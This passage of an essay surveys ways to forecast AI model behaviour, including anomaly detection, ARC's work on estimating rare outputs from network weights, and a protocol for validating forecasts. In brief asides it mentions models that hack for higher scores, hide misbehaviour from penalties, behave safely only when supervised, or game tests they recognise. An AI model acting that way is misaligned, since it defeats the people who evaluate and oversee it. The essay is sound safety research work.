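A developer who can't predict what a model will do in unfamiliar conditions could still have it stop when they arise. The theory would then only have to predict whether the developer's forecasts for familiar conditions still apply.

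Suppose one overnight request in 10,000 falls outside the refund model's domain of validity. A detector that catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag about 10,100 of every million requests, and only 99 of those flags would be correct. The detector is still usable if flagged requests wait for a human in the morning, but useless if each flag shuts down the whole service.

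It is difficult to define what counts as outside the training data. A detector that compares requests with that data would flag a request written in Icelandic. It might miss the end of human supervision, which changes almost nothing in the text but could make a model dangerous if it is safe only when supervised. The detector therefore has to respond to the same changes that the model responds to.

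The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, hopes to use mechanistic anomaly detection to work out why a model's answers are usually good, then flag any answer that looks good for a different reason. In the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer admits that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to explain how it would work.

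### Estimating rare outputs from a network's structure

ARC has made more progress on bounding rates. It wants to use a network's weights to calculate how often a behaviour will occur, without waiting for it to appear in a test. Suppose the refund model pays out wrongly only when a request has two unusual features, each of which appears in one request in 10,000. If the features are independent, the failure rate is one in 100 million, and testers would need about 300 million requests without a failure to establish a bound that low. Someone who could detect both features inside the network could estimate how often each occurs from a million requests and multiply the two rates, but the result would be reliable only if the features were in fact independent.

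Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on three small language models, with one, two and four layers, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The rare event was a model choosing a particular token after a random string, such as a run of hexadecimal digits or Spanish words. They ran about 4.3 billion strings of each type through each model to find the true rates, then picked tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

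Their best structural method records the model's final internal state on each run and splits it into the part along a direction that leads to the rare token and the remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of those that produce the token.

Its competitor was importance sampling, which looks for inputs that cause the rare output, tries them more often than they normally occur and corrects for the difference. For example, if a search raises the chance of the output from one in a million to one in 100, each hit counts as a ten-thousandth of a hit.

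Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better than the structural method. This was a setback for ARC, although importance sampling works only if the search finds an example, which is a weakness that matters for safety. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that scrambles its input like a cryptographic hash function. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A search could likewise fail if a model misbehaves only when it receives a very unusual signal.

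ARC then moved to a simpler problem. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study basic networks with random, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs. Take a single neuron that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If it has two independent standard normal inputs with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the sum is also standard normal, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The neuron's average output is therefore exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 10,000 random runs would estimate this value with a typical error of about 0.006.

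In later layers the totals are no longer exactly normal, and the neurons are correlated. The method, called cumulant propagation, carries a short description of the distribution from layer to layer. This description consists of averages, covariances, and corrections for departures from a normal distribution, called higher-order cumulants. With cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error shrinks roughly as 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width.

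Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed depth and a small enough error, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor of about n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the kind of neuron described above. At a width of 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the unoptimised programs often take longer to run than sampling.

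The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,700 samples. With the same computation, ordinary sampling would usually have produced no cases. If errors of that size were normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, s would be about 0.12, and a safety margin of 2.3 would be enough for 99.9 per cent confidence.

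Safety guarantees are needed for trained networks, but this result covers only random ones. ARC compares it to the base case of a proof by induction, where the next step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. Training builds structure that the current method would miss, and ARC suspects that its estimators will need "advice", gathered during training, about which corrections to track. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, which they suggest may be because the method's accuracy is assured only for random networks.

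### Which errors matter

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies a new structural method to Wu and Hilton's three trained models. The method approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the internal states pass each of six stages, the final event has a probability of one in a million. After each stage, the method discards the states that failed, copies the ones that passed and moves the copies at random, so that it always has enough states near the event.

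Parulekar and Liu also questioned how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero, which the scoring formula couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which a developer estimating an unknown rate would not have. Parulekar and Liu's scoring can handle zeros, and when it penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat importance sampling at all three model sizes. It also beat the older structural method on two of the three models and roughly tied with it on the third.

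But the older method won when underestimates cost much more. One such score, for a true rate p and an estimate q, is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. The older method tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and here that bias acted as a safety margin. The new method is more accurate on average but makes some large underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to the real internal states not fitting their assumed distribution well. A developer would do better to use the less biased method and add an explicit margin, but choosing that margin requires knowing how large the errors get.

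All of this concerns single tokens, but an agent's dangerous behaviour takes many steps. The estimates also require a trained or partly trained network, so they can support a decision to release a model or stop its training, but not a decision to start training.

### ARC's bet

Winer describes the plan as a pipeline: detect structure as training adds it, use that structure to improve the estimator, estimate the chance of a catastrophe on realistic inputs, and train the model to reduce that estimate. Most of these parts are still ideas, apart from the estimators for random networks. Winer says it would be "a huge red flag" if researchers kept failing to find good small examples of the structure-detection step.

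Among current theoretical programmes, ARC's makes unusually testable predictions about behaviour. Its matching sampling principle holds that for any network architecture, some method that reasons from the weights estimates at least as well as sampling does. Wu and colleagues point out that a broader version would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. ARC is running a public contest on AIcrowd to improve its estimators for random networks. The contest ranks entries by accuracy under a fixed computing budget and allows sampling, so a sampling method could win.

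Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, returned as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, which is also a recruitment notice, he puts the chance of ARC achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete at about 10 per cent. He thinks it very likely that every behaviour of a network has an explanation, but more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than training the network was. If the approach fails, he expects a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

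David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, became sceptical of the plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he objects that some of what a network contains can't and shouldn't be explained, and that ARC has no clear way to tell those parts from the ones that need explaining. For instance, a language model has to know that Paris is the capital of France, but no deeper principle makes this true. A commenter who had returned to ARC replied that its answers in 2026 are bolder and easier to prove wrong.

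### How deep the theory has to go

Soares would consider all four uses inadequate. They all depend on measured cases, and in his view only a theory of the mind being built could carry over to conditions that no laboratory can reproduce. The rate bound is especially vulnerable to this criticism because someone has to think of a failure before they can estimate its rate.

Simon and colleagues expect local theories to be useful long before a complete one exists, and engineering history supports this. Engineers could use Paris's law and the beam formula on the same bridge without first unifying them. But developers would often have to use several local theories in a chain, and the errors accumulate. Suppose three successive forecasts have s values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If the errors are independent, the combined s is √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25), or 0.71, and the safety margin is about 150. If all three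 are wrong for the same reason, the s values add up to 1.2, and the margin is about 5,000.

A third view is that developers can do without theory if they measure carefully and keep correcting their models. Even Christiano thinks this has a fair chance of working. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, although he adds that developers could easily fail to apply sound methods well enough. He also doubts that watching the methods fail would show people how to fix them. He thinks a model that hacks into Hugging Face for a higher score differs from one that would try to take over a government mainly in how capable it is.

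If he is right about that similarity, we can learn something about the dangerous models by measuring today's, which supports the case for measurement. But a habit of hiding misbehaviour to avoid penalties would carry over too. Much of the disagreement depends on how different the first truly dangerous system will be from the last one tested safely. Fitted curves with realistic error margins may be enough if it differs only in degree. But if its behaviour has different causes, the curves will stop predicting it without warning, and only a theory that covers those causes would help.

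### Predicting a more intelligent system

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that people can't make any of these forecasts for a system much more intelligent than themselves. They consider prediction a more basic problem than alignment, because nobody can know that a system has good values without knowing what it will tend to do.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in a 2021 paper that no program can judge the safety of every AI system. Their argument relies on Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose an AI system runs any program it receives and starts hurting people if that program stops. A checker that could always tell whether this system would hurt people could also tell whether any program would stop, which Turing proved impossible.

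Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this does not rule out engineering a particular system to behave reliably. By the same reasoning, no program can tell for every device whether it will behave like a calculator, yet engineers make reliable calculators. Kuhn's shorter version, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, argues that developers must therefore show that their own system is not one of the unpredictable ones.

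Their other argument starts from the claim that an intelligent system can't be certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If a fairly simple procedure could predict whether the system's decisions will be safe, the system could run it on itself and find out beforehand. They conclude that no such procedure exists.

The argument depends heavily on certainty, which engineers don't need. A shopkeeper may not know what she will decide about next year's stock but can be almost sure that she won't decide to burn down the shop. The procedure doesn't have to be simple either, since a developer could spend weeks calculating one failure rate. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an outsider could in principle predict a person's decision from the state of their brain, using far more computation than the decision takes.

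People can predict a property of a system's behaviour without predicting each action. A weak chess player can't guess a grandmaster's next move but can safely bet on who will win the game. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output, but they reply that someone still has to show that the system has the property in question. The bet on the grandmaster relies on a long record of games played under the same rules, and no such record exists for an AI system in conditions that nobody has observed.

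An AI system might also learn about a forecast and change its behaviour. Forecasts based on test results are especially vulnerable, because a system that recognises the tests can control the results. A forecast calculated from the system's weights would be harder to manipulate, which is one of the better reasons to pursue ARC's approach even though it is unlikely to succeed.

### A validation protocol

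Developers could test any of these partial theories without first settling how deep a theory must go. A fair trial would have five parts:

1. Before training starts, the forecasters register their predictions with an outside body. They name the model, dataset, behaviour, test questions and judge, and give a range for each rate as well as a best guess.
2. They fit their method only on weaker models. The test uses stronger models and datasets that other people have chosen.
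3. They register their best estimate separately from any safety margin. If they quietly add caution to the estimate, nobody can measure s.
4. They compare their forecasts with a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change. OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 failed to beat that one.
5. They publish every result, including the misses and the forecasts for training runs that the developer cancelled.

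Researchers already follow parts of this. Wu and Hilton, for example, developed their methods on four types of input and tested them on the other four only after the methods were final.

A trial like this can check typical errors much better than extreme ones. Twenty independent forecasts would measure s to within about 16 per cent. But confirming that the true rate exceeds a 99.9 per cent limit in fewer than one in 1,000 forecasts would take 3,000 independent forecasts without a miss, and no company will train 3,000 large models. Rare failures also take many trials to count. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within 10 per cent takes about 100 failures, and so about 100 million trials. Even Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs would produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times. Forecasters could check most of their predictions at rates near one in 10,000, where a million trials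 are enough, but they would have to assume that the method works equally well for rarer failures.

Acting on a forecast can also hide whether it was right. If a developer rejects every dataset the forecaster flags, nobody learns how many were harmless. To find out, the developer should train isolated models on a random sample of the rejected datasets.

When a forecast misses, the forecasters have to decide whether to increase s or narrow the domain of validity. They will be tempted to explain the miss away, as bridge designers did with the storm failures before Tacoma Narrows, so someone else should investigate what went wrong.
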